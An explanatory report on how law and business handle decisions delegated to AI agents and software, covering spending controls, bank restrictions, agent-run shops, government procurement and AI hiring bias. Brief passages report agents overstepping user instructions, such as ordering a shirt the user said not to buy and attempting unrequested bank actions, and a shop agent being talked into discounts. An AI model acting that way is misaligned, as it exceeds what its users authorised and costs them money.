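Australia has mostly authorised automated decisions one statute at a time. Its social security law, for example, lets the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as its secretary's own. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) showed why such provisions matter. A taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his debt. The Federal Court held by a majority that the letter did not bind the tax office, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to release him from the interest.

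Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients on the basis of automated calculations. In 2023, a royal commission into the scheme recommended a clearer legal framework for automation in government services, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. Under a separate change to privacy law, from 10 December 2026 organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in a computer program that makes a significant decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. This probably covers many programs whose recommendations a person signs, but organisations only have to disclose that use.

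The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, although some states regulate AI in hiring. The main rules for federal agencies are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce measures such as testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal.

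An agency can meet these requirements without having an official approve each decision, and its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. Mark and Morison place it among policies that strongly promote federal use of AI. They argue that the United States, the EU and China have all moved towards softer rules since 2024, although their reasons for regulating AI differ. The EU's delay and Britain's new Act fit that description, but governments have not relaxed every rule, as the Council's defence of Article 22 shows.

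### Which decisions the law leaves free

These laws tend to be strictest about final decisions against a person. The EU's directive on data protection in policing, for example, refers to decisions with an "adverse legal effect". The rules are generally weaker for choosing which cases to examine, for decisions in a person's favour and for payments between companies. The table applies the two main EU laws to six decisions.

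| Decision | Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? | Is it on the AI Act's high-risk list? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a job applicant | Yes | Yes |
| Rank applications for a recruiter to read | Probably, if the recruiter relies heavily on the ranking | Yes |
| Stop a benefit | Yes, but national law can authorise automation | Yes |
| Grant a benefit | Yes, but the recipient has little reason to complain | Yes |
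| Choose tax returns to audit | Unclear | Generally not |
| Pay a company's invoice | No | No |

Payments between companies fall outside both laws because they don't involve a decision about an individual. Contract law often doesn't require a human decision either. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed their actions. Individual industries and public bodies have their own rules about payments, but a private company can usually let an agent pay an ordinary invoice if company policy allows it.

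Tax audits show how lightly the law can regulate triage. The AI Act's preamble excludes administrative proceedings by tax authorities from its high-risk category for law enforcement, and the GDPR's preamble accepts that national law may authorise automated monitoring for tax evasion. An audit can be expensive and stressful, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing. Taxpayers may also be unable to learn why they were chosen. Mark and Morison report that the US Internal Revenue Service will not release the training or methodology behind the AI model it uses to select audits.

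The AI Act treats filtering job applications and prioritising emergency calls as high-risk, although both are triage. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, partly because it was too opaque. *Pintarich* shows that even a favourable outcome can be invalid if no human decided it.

Governments also automate many adverse decisions. Dutch speeding fines and German tax assessments can legally be automated because lawmakers specifically authorised it. The severity of a decision is therefore a poor guide to whether the law requires a person to make it. A better guide is whether the decision concerns an individual and still requires judgement. If it does, automating it will often require new legislation, at least for a European public authority, and this may take years.

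### Protection or a nominal signature

Supporters of mandatory human decisions argue that a person can notice relevant facts that never reached the agent, such as a missing road sign. Someone who faces a serious penalty has a reasonable claim to an explanation from an official who can change the result. A human decision also slows the process down. If every benefit termination needs an official's attention, a faulty agent can't stop 100,000 payments overnight.

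Much of this depends on a reviewer actually looking at the case, which a legal requirement doesn't guarantee. An employer loses little when it wrongly rejects an applicant, so if the law requires a reviewer, the employer has every reason to buy the cheapest review that regulators will accept. A two-second glance costs a few cents and catches almost no mistakes, but it produces the same signature as a careful review.

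A nominal reviewer's signature can even leave people worse off than full automation would. The GDPR's duty to give people meaningful information about the logic of a decision applies most clearly when the decision is fully automated. An employer that openly lets an agent reject applicants has to provide this information and a way to contest the result. If it adds a nominal reviewer, it can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. The SCHUFA ruling and Britain's definition of meaningful involvement both make that argument harder, but a regulator still has to find out what the reviewer does in practice.

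A rule that requires a human to make the final decision can also fail to prevent harm earlier in the process. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, supports human oversight and gives the example of a system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious. The applicant then waits for help while the agency reviews the case. An official may eventually make the right decision, but the agent's triage has already harmed a family that needed the money for rent.

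Mandatory human decisions are easiest to defend when cases are few, the stakes are high and the reviewer can investigate independently. An official who decides whether to remove a child from their parents should meet the family rather than rely on an agent's summary. For millions of routine decisions, Britain's approach of allowing automation and providing human review on request may use officials' time better. But it protects only people who know about the decision and challenge it. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, very few patients appealed, even when they had a great deal to lose.

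## Spending

The law does not restrict most payments between companies, and companies let software spend their money long before AI agents existed. On stock exchanges, trading programs choose what to buy and at what price faster than a trader can read the screen. In online advertising, software bids while a web page loads to show an advertisement to the person opening it. Retailers use simpler programs that reorder stock when it falls to a set level, usually the expected sales during the delivery time plus a reserve. A café that uses 20 bags of coffee a day, waits five days for a delivery and keeps 30 bags in reserve would reorder when it has 130 bags left (20 × 5 + 30).

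These programs worked because their mistakes were easy to contain. Each program had a cap. For example, a Google advertiser may pay up to twice their average daily budget on a busy day, but no more than 30.4 times that budget in a month. People also noticed mistakes quickly, since a trader sees a loss within seconds and a shop manager sees an overfull storeroom within weeks. The seller was another company, which could look after its own interests and might agree to cancel a purchase that was obviously a mistake.

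Fast feedback does little to limit losses unless spending is also capped. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million, partly because the company had no control that could block orders once they exceeded its capital limits.

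AI agents can also make purchases that are hard to reduce to a price and a quantity, such as a hotel stay or an advertising agency's services. Even so, *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller thinks business purchases may suit agents because companies tend to have explicit rules for them.

### How a company authorises an agent to pay

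Mercury, an American provider of business accounts, launched virtual cards for AI agents in August 2026. Virtual cards exist only as a number, and some businesses were already giving their agents ordinary ones. Agents can use Mercury's Agent Cards to complete a purchase without anyone approving it (PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*), so a company that issues one has delegated those purchases.

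The company first gives the agent its own payment card. As Mercury's *Agent cards* explains, a person creates the card in Mercury's app. The agent then retrieves the number, expiry date and security code through a software connection and enters them at the checkout. The agent can't retrieve the details of the company's other cards. A separate card also makes it easy to tell the agent's purchases from an employee's, and a person can freeze it without stopping anyone else's spending.

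The person also sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can't raise the limit, unfreeze its card or create another agent card, because being able to do any of these would effectively leave it with no limit. But the limit resets each period, so if a card allows $500 a day and nobody notices a faulty agent for ten days, the company could lose $5,000.

A list of permitted sellers narrows the agent's choices further. Mercury's customers can choose which merchants and spending categories a card works for, and the system declines everything else. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide from another payments company, gives the example of a travel-booking agent that can pay only airlines and hotels. Such a list doesn't control what the agent buys from those sellers, so the card would still pay for a flight to the wrong city. Stripe's customers can loosen these limits, or remove them for agents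 they trust, so changing a card's settings can give an agent much more authority.

Some systems add a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. Google created the best-known design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, one mandate tells the seller which goods the agent may buy, and a second tells the payment companies that it may pay for them. The protocol has two modes:

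- With the user present, the agent assembles a basket, and the user sees the final contents and price and signs for them. This is case-by-case approval.
- With the user absent, the user signs a set of conditions in advance, such as buying a pair of shoes if the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it signs for that purchase with its own key. This is delegated authority.

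AP2 requires an agent working in the second mode to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before the user signs. A seller who is unsure whether a product meets the conditions can require the user to come back and confirm. The seller and the payment companies then check the purchase against the signed conditions with ordinary code, because a language model might misread them. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the user's approval screen can't use a language model either.

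The last part is a log. Mercury records the amount, seller and date of each purchase, along with certain requests for the card's details. Verifiable Intent, a standard Mastercard announced in March 2026, goes further by linking the customer's identity, instructions and purchase in one record that is hard to alter (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*). Visa provides agent-specific card tokens, and users confirm their instructions with a passkey, usually a fingerprint or face scan on their own device.

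Consumers have so far kept more control than businesses. Visa expects people to approve most of their agents' purchases at first (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Mastercard has announced a service for businesses that could, for example, let a coffee shop authorise an agent to buy web and advertising services for a campaign. OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy their own computing services within limits the user sets (Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*). These purchases would suit delegation well because they are small and frequent and their prices are easy to check.

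### When an agent buys the wrong thing

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still buy the wrong things. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The agent has permission to make every payment, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. A signed mandate proves what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted.

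Sometimes it is unclear whether the user even authorised the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects them. The agent may have used access the user granted weeks earlier for something else.

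AP2's mandates can serve as evidence in such a dispute, but the specification does not cover how to resolve one or whether the user, the agent's developer, the seller or a payment company should bear the loss. The card companies have started to give different answers. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*). According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, Visa's rules from October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, but do not set out a procedure for disputes. Chargeflow sells software for handling payment disputes, so it has an interest in making the risk sound serious.

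A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require evidence linking the records of the different companies involved. Wagman, who runs an AI company, wants a rule that settles liability in advance, perhaps by putting the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud.

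These gaps should slow consumers more than companies. Mercury's terms already make its business customers responsible for an agent's purchases, as they are for an employee's, although customers keep their normal right to dispute a charge. A company can treat a few bad purchases as a cost of using agents and set the card's limit based on how much it can afford to lose. A family has far fewer purchases over which to spread the loss from a mistake such as paying for the wrong holiday.

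### Why banks block outside agents

An agent can manage someone's money only if their bank allows it, and in October 2026 several of the largest American banks refused. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still let certain companies view their account information. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, at least until it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents while it builds its own tools to protect customers.

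The banks have a real security problem. Some customers have given agents their usernames and passwords, and a bank can't easily call a payment unauthorised when the customer shared the login (Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*). People familiar with the matter said some agents had tried to do things that no user seemed to have requested. The problem may still be rare. The chief executive of Charles Schwab, a broker that also blocks outside agents, gets a daily count of blocked attempts and said there were "not many".

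The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from an account that pays almost nothing to one that pays 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. A bank that worried only about errors could cap agents' transfers at a small amount, as Mercury caps their purchases. A complete ban suggests that the banks also want to protect their deposits.

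These restrictions mostly concern consumers' accounts. They do not prevent a company from giving an agent a card.

### Agents that ran small businesses

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, have tried giving agents much broader spending authority. In their first experiment, in spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

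The shop lost money, and its assets fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Customers could also talk it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a shop.

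A second phase, described in December 2025, went better. Newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then had few weeks with a loss. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the first one disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The required checks seem to have helped more than the AI supervisor, perhaps because both agents had the same tendency to please people.

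Andon Labs then moved to businesses that serve the public. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes two agents, Mona and Luna, which manage a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. They handle prices, stock and suppliers, and choose staff. Luna's shop took more than $1,000 in its first four days, before costs. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed, and Luna had trouble matching prices to demand.

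Duet, who works for the World Economic Forum, blames these failures partly on unclear limits and goals. The Forum promotes its own system for documenting what an agent may do. Clearer limits would have helped only partly. A cap would have reduced the cost of Mona's order, but a list of permitted sellers would not have stopped it, because a legitimate supplier can sell a café things it doesn't need. To stop it, someone would have had to compare the order with the menu.

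A few shops are too small a sample to show how often agents make bad purchases, and today's best models are stronger than those in the first experiments. But the mistakes were small because the budgets were small, and the agents did worst when customers had something to gain from persuading them. Automatic reordering didn't have this weakness because it followed a formula that nobody could persuade. An agent that can read a supplier's email can be persuaded to pay a higher price by either a good argument or a dishonest one.

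### Contracts and payments in government

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become his government's minister for public procurement. He promised it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped citizens obtain official documents.

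Diella received less authority than the title of virtual minister suggests. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, but transferred no decisions about contracts to Diella. Rama said those decisions would move gradually from ministries to AI, but the government did not explain at the time what human oversight there would be. On that evidence, Diella had no delegated authority, though it could gain real authority by drafting tenders or scoring bids for officials to approve.

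The people who build and configure Diella would also hold a good deal of power. A national agency developed the system, and in December 2025 prosecutors accused the agency's director of manipulating tenders. The accusation did not concern decisions by Diella, but anyone who can change how software scores bids may be able to favour a company without meeting it.

The United States went further in practice without appointing an AI minister. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning Veterans Affairs could do without them.

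The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out most of the document. It recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It also had to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, with no information about what they could do. The programmer who wrote it told ProPublica that nobody should run his code and simply act on its output.

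The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and that it had decided to cancel nearly 600. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the contracts marked by the tool had ended. The case is therefore good evidence that a government used AI for triage and recommendations, but weaker evidence that the AI controlled the outcome. It also shows that a government under political pressure can move quickly even when a decision needs a lot of judgement.

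Paying a bill is harder to delegate in the US government, because an official is personally liable for improper payments. A federal certifying officer must vouch that a payment is legal and correct before the government makes it, and must by law repay it if it turns out to be improper. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable care. An AI agent can't repay money, so an officer who let one approve payments would still be liable for its errors and, to be excused, would have to show that trusting it was reasonable.

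But the rule does not require an officer to read every invoice. Agencies may check smaller payments by statistical sampling, and the law generally protects an officer who relies on the sample in good faith. GAO has long accepted that officers who certify payments from an automated system must rely on its controls. An agency could probably use AI agents this way without a new law if it tested them well enough. Personal liability would encourage officers to insist on good tests.

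### Who approves spending now

Arrangements differ at least as much between types of spending as between firms and governments. The table gives typical arrangements in large firms and in the US federal government. Individual organisations vary, especially in how large a payment must be before a person looks at it.

| Decision | Who approves it in a firm | Who approves it in the US government |
|---|---|---|
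| Small capped purchase | An employee, or increasingly an agent within a card's limits | An employee with a government card, usually up to $15,000 |
| Invoice payment | Software if the invoice matches the order and delivery, otherwise a person | A certifying officer, often relying on software and samples |
| Supplier negotiation | A buyer, or an agent within set terms for some smaller suppliers | A contracting officer |
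| Contract award | A manager with authority to sign | A contracting officer |
| Budget allocation | Executives and the board | Congress, then agency leaders |

Firms have delegated ordinary invoices to software for years, because having a person check most invoices would cost more than the errors it prevented. The new risk is giving one agent too many steps in the payment process. Companies usually have different people add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment, so that no one person can pay an invented company. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to all three steps could undo decades of financial controls. Splitting the steps between several agents helps less if they all run on the same model, because the same forged invoice could deceive all of them.

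Negotiation needs more judgement, but companies can limit it to terms they have approved in advance. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes Walmart's early trial of Pactum's software, which negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and got longer to pay. Two Walmart employees co-wrote the article, so it is not an independent evaluation, but the trial shows how a firm can delegate the bargaining while still setting the limits itself. Many of these suppliers were too small for a buyer to spend much time on, so the realistic alternative was often no negotiation.

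Awarding a large contract is harder to delegate because the choice involves quality, reliability and the risk of depending on one supplier. The company may not know for years whether it chose well, and it can't easily leave the contract if it didn't. Budget allocation has the same problem, and managers compete for the money. An agent can compare the options in both cases, but executives are likely to keep the decisions for themselves.

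For small purchases and negotiation, firms will delegate spending to AI agents well before governments do. A firm can give an agent a payment card right away, answers mainly to its owners if the agent wastes money, and rarely owes a losing supplier an explanation. In a US agency, a contracting officer with written authority generally has to sign each contract. A company that loses the bid can formally protest, and the agency must then justify its choice.

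The claim is much weaker for payments that follow fixed rules. Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, receives more than a billion claims a year from doctors and hospitals under its traditional programme. Software processes nearly all of them, and reviewers examine the medical records for fewer than 1%. The government estimated that about $32 billion of the programme's payments in 2024 were improper, although that figure includes payments that only lacked the right documents. These systems are not AI agents, but they show that a government will let software pay out large sums when the law defines who is owed what, and will keep doing so despite large errors.

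## Hiring and firing

Software can pay a bill because a contract or a law settles what is owed. Employers have also delegated parts of hiring for years, although nothing comparable settles who deserves a job. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys of American human resources staff in which the share of organisations using AI for this work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. These figures cover any use of AI, including help with writing a job advert, so they are weak evidence of how much authority employers have handed over, which varies with the stage of the application.

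### Who decides at each stage

| Stage | Who has formal authority | Who often has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | The employer | The advertising platform's software, which picks who sees the advert |
| Screening | A recruiter | Software that filters or ranks, and whoever set it up |
| Interview | A recruiter | The interviewer, who gathers the facts that others will judge |
| Offer | A recruiter or manager | The same person, but only over candidates who got this far |

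An employer writes a job advert and may choose its target audience, but an advertising platform's software determines who in that audience sees it. People can therefore miss the chance to apply without anyone rejecting them. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and aimed them at the same broad audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 85% women for supermarket cashier adverts and 90% men for timber worker adverts.

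Software has the most authority at the screening stage. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites a survey of American, British and German executives. Among those whose organisations had software for managing recruitment, over 90% relied on it to filter or rank candidates. Eighty-eight percent agreed that employers lose qualified people whose CVs don't exactly match the job description.

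A low ranking can end an application without any decision to reject it, whereas a filter at least produces one. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 40 of 400 ranked applications. When somebody later closes the vacancy, the system emails the other 360 applicants, although neither the recruiter nor the software ever judged them unsuitable.

The employer keeps some authority by choosing what the software selects for. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) examines three firms in Mexico that recruit for jobs such as warehouse work and driving. They pay a hiring platform to train models that screen applicants so that fewer workers leave within 90 days. Each firm chooses this target once, and the model then applies it to every applicant. The choice is important because the applicant most likely to stay may not be the one who would do the job best.

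### The AI interview experiment

Interviews take more of a recruiter's time than almost any other part of hiring, and until recently software could not conduct them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested job interviews conducted by voice AI, working with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month.

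PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned about 60% of eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 20% to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 20% choose. The voice agent and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes, and could ask follow-up questions. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. Human recruiters reviewed the interview and test results and made every hiring decision.

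Of the applications assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% led to a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again find a 12% rise in offers, more job starts and better retention. They also report that workers hired after an AI interview were no less productive.

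Most of PSG's recruiters had expected the opposite. In a survey, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 13% thought the AI would improve retention.

Recruiters may simply have been more lenient with applicants the AI had interviewed. They assessed their own interviews after conducting them, but assessed the AI's from recordings and transcripts, and perhaps it is easier to be generous to someone you haven't talked to. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90, entirely because they gave the AI's fewer 1s. But if recruiters had just lowered their standards, more of the people they hired should have dropped out. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. This suggests that the AI's interviews gave recruiters better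 information. The 2026 version attributes this to consistency, since human interviewers each ask slightly different things.

Most applicants didn't mind being interviewed by an AI, and 78% picked it when they had a choice. It probably helped that the AI could interview them immediately. Those who picked it had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 5% ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7% of its interviews. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of respondents in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. This result is less certain than the others because only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

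The median time from application to first day was 22 days for people hired with the AI and 19 for those hired with a human interviewer. For successful applicants in the remote process, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 with the AI, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted.

The savings also depend on local wages. If an AI system costs *F* to set up, and each interview costs *c*<sub>H</sub> with a person and *c*<sub>AI</sub> with the AI, the employer breaks even after

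*n* = *F* / (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>AI</sub>)

interviews. Jabarian and Henkel assume a set-up cost of $10,000 and, at their lowest AI price, $1.30 per interview. At Philippine wages a human interview costs about $2.48, so the employer needs 8,475 interviews to break even. In a high-wage country, where one costs about $6.37, it needs only 1,972.

Once interviews are cheap and immediate, the recruiter's review becomes the slow and expensive step. That gives employers a reason to automate it next, but the experiment doesn't show whether they should, because the AI never chose whom to hire. It also followed only the people PSG hired, so it provides no evidence about good applicants whom recruiters turned away. A month is a short time to judge a worker, and results for call centres may not apply to jobs with fewer applicants and less predictable work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at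 Recruiting?* reports that Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. The paper discloses that he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

PSG was already using software to reject some applicants before the interview. The software gave each online applicant an "engagement score" based on how much detail they had supplied, and the process screened out anyone who scored below a threshold. People still made every decision to hire.

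### What happens when software chooses

There is some evidence on software that selects people, mostly about who gets an interview. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes a field experiment at a technology company that let an algorithm pick candidates for interview. The algorithm's picks were 14% more likely than those of human screeners to pass the interviews and receive an offer. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, covers 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

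Both studies suggest that human judgement in hiring is less valuable than managers think, at least when measured by the employer's own results. *Better Together* (2025) found gains from a more cautious arrangement, in which an AI interviews applicants and reports to recruiters, but a hiring manager still decides who passes.

Employers are already automating the assessment that PSG left to people. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as widely used to assess applicants' recorded answers. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examines 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and finds none that established that AI could safely make final employment decisions. Few researchers have tested this directly, so the finding reflects a lack of evidence more than evidence that AI is unsafe.

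### Bias in language models that screen applicants

Language models can treat otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the name. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan used three models to match CVs to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%.

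*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern. Five well-known models scored about 361,000 invented CVs. They gave women slightly higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. These gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by only a few percentage points. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tasks, and developers have since replaced the models in both. An employer therefore can't assume that its system is unbiased, or biased in a particular direction, without testing it.

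Language models can have hiring biases that people don't. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer CVs they wrote to equally good ones written by people or by other models. In its simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Checking the results by race and sex would not reveal this bias.

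Human recruiters discriminate too. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and those with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply. An applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter can try elsewhere, but many employers may use the same model, so an applicant it underrates may get the same result from all of them.

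Adding a person to the process may not correct this. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates with or without AI recommendations. Participants picked white and non-white candidates at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases, which left the AI with most of the real authority even though people formally made each choice.

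### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit will help settle who is responsible for such results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and was rejected every time. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

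American discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here means a legal representative, which can be a company, not an AI agent. Workday argued that it only sells software. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed because the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. Lin saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

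Lin described a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be. But she dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate. That mainly leaves a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whatever anyone intended.

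A software maker is not the employer's agent if its program takes no part in deciding whom to reject, as when an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied this distinction when it allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The group includes people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. It leaves out people who failed only criteria that the employer had chosen, even if Workday's software applied those criteria.

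Workday argued that its AI made no recommendations, because the AI could not reject anyone without the employer's involvement. Lin answered that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically. One of Workday's tools labels how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and she held that a "low" could count as a denied recommendation. In effect, the court was willing to look for real authority as well as formal authority. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Fewer people than that were rejected, because one person can apply for hundreds of jobs, and the figure includes rejections in which Workday's AI played no part.

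AI agents will make the court's distinction harder to apply. An employer might tell an agent to find "energetic people who will fit in with a young team". If the agent then ranks older applicants lower, it is unclear whether it has applied the employer's criterion or its own interpretation of a vague phrase. Vendors will have a reason to attribute as much of an agent's behaviour as possible to the customer's settings.

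No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). In two November filings, summarised in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Workday asked the court to refuse wider class actions and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

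The first argument may be a serious problem for a group claim. The second is weaker, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Someone would have to compare rejection rates by age to show whether the features hurt older applicants, and Workday says the data lack ages. A hearing on both motions, set for 9 March 2027, will decide whether applicants can sue together. This matters because few people could afford to prove a statistical pattern alone.

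In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants argue that Eightfold, which sells candidate-scoring software, is in effect producing credit-style reports on them. If so, American consumer reporting law would entitle applicants to know about the report and to dispute errors. The plaintiffs have to prove only that the law covers these scores, not that the scores discriminate. A win for them would attach duties to the score itself, whoever makes the final decision, as the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling did.

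### What American states require

State laws on AI in employment mostly regulate results and require employers to inform applicants. They leave employers free to let software reject people. For example, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Employers can still delegate rejections to an agent, so the law should encourage them to test their agents more than it discourages delegation.

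Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use AI. California's civil rights regulator adopted rules in 2025 that apply discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Those records could make a pattern like the one Mobley alleges much easier to find.

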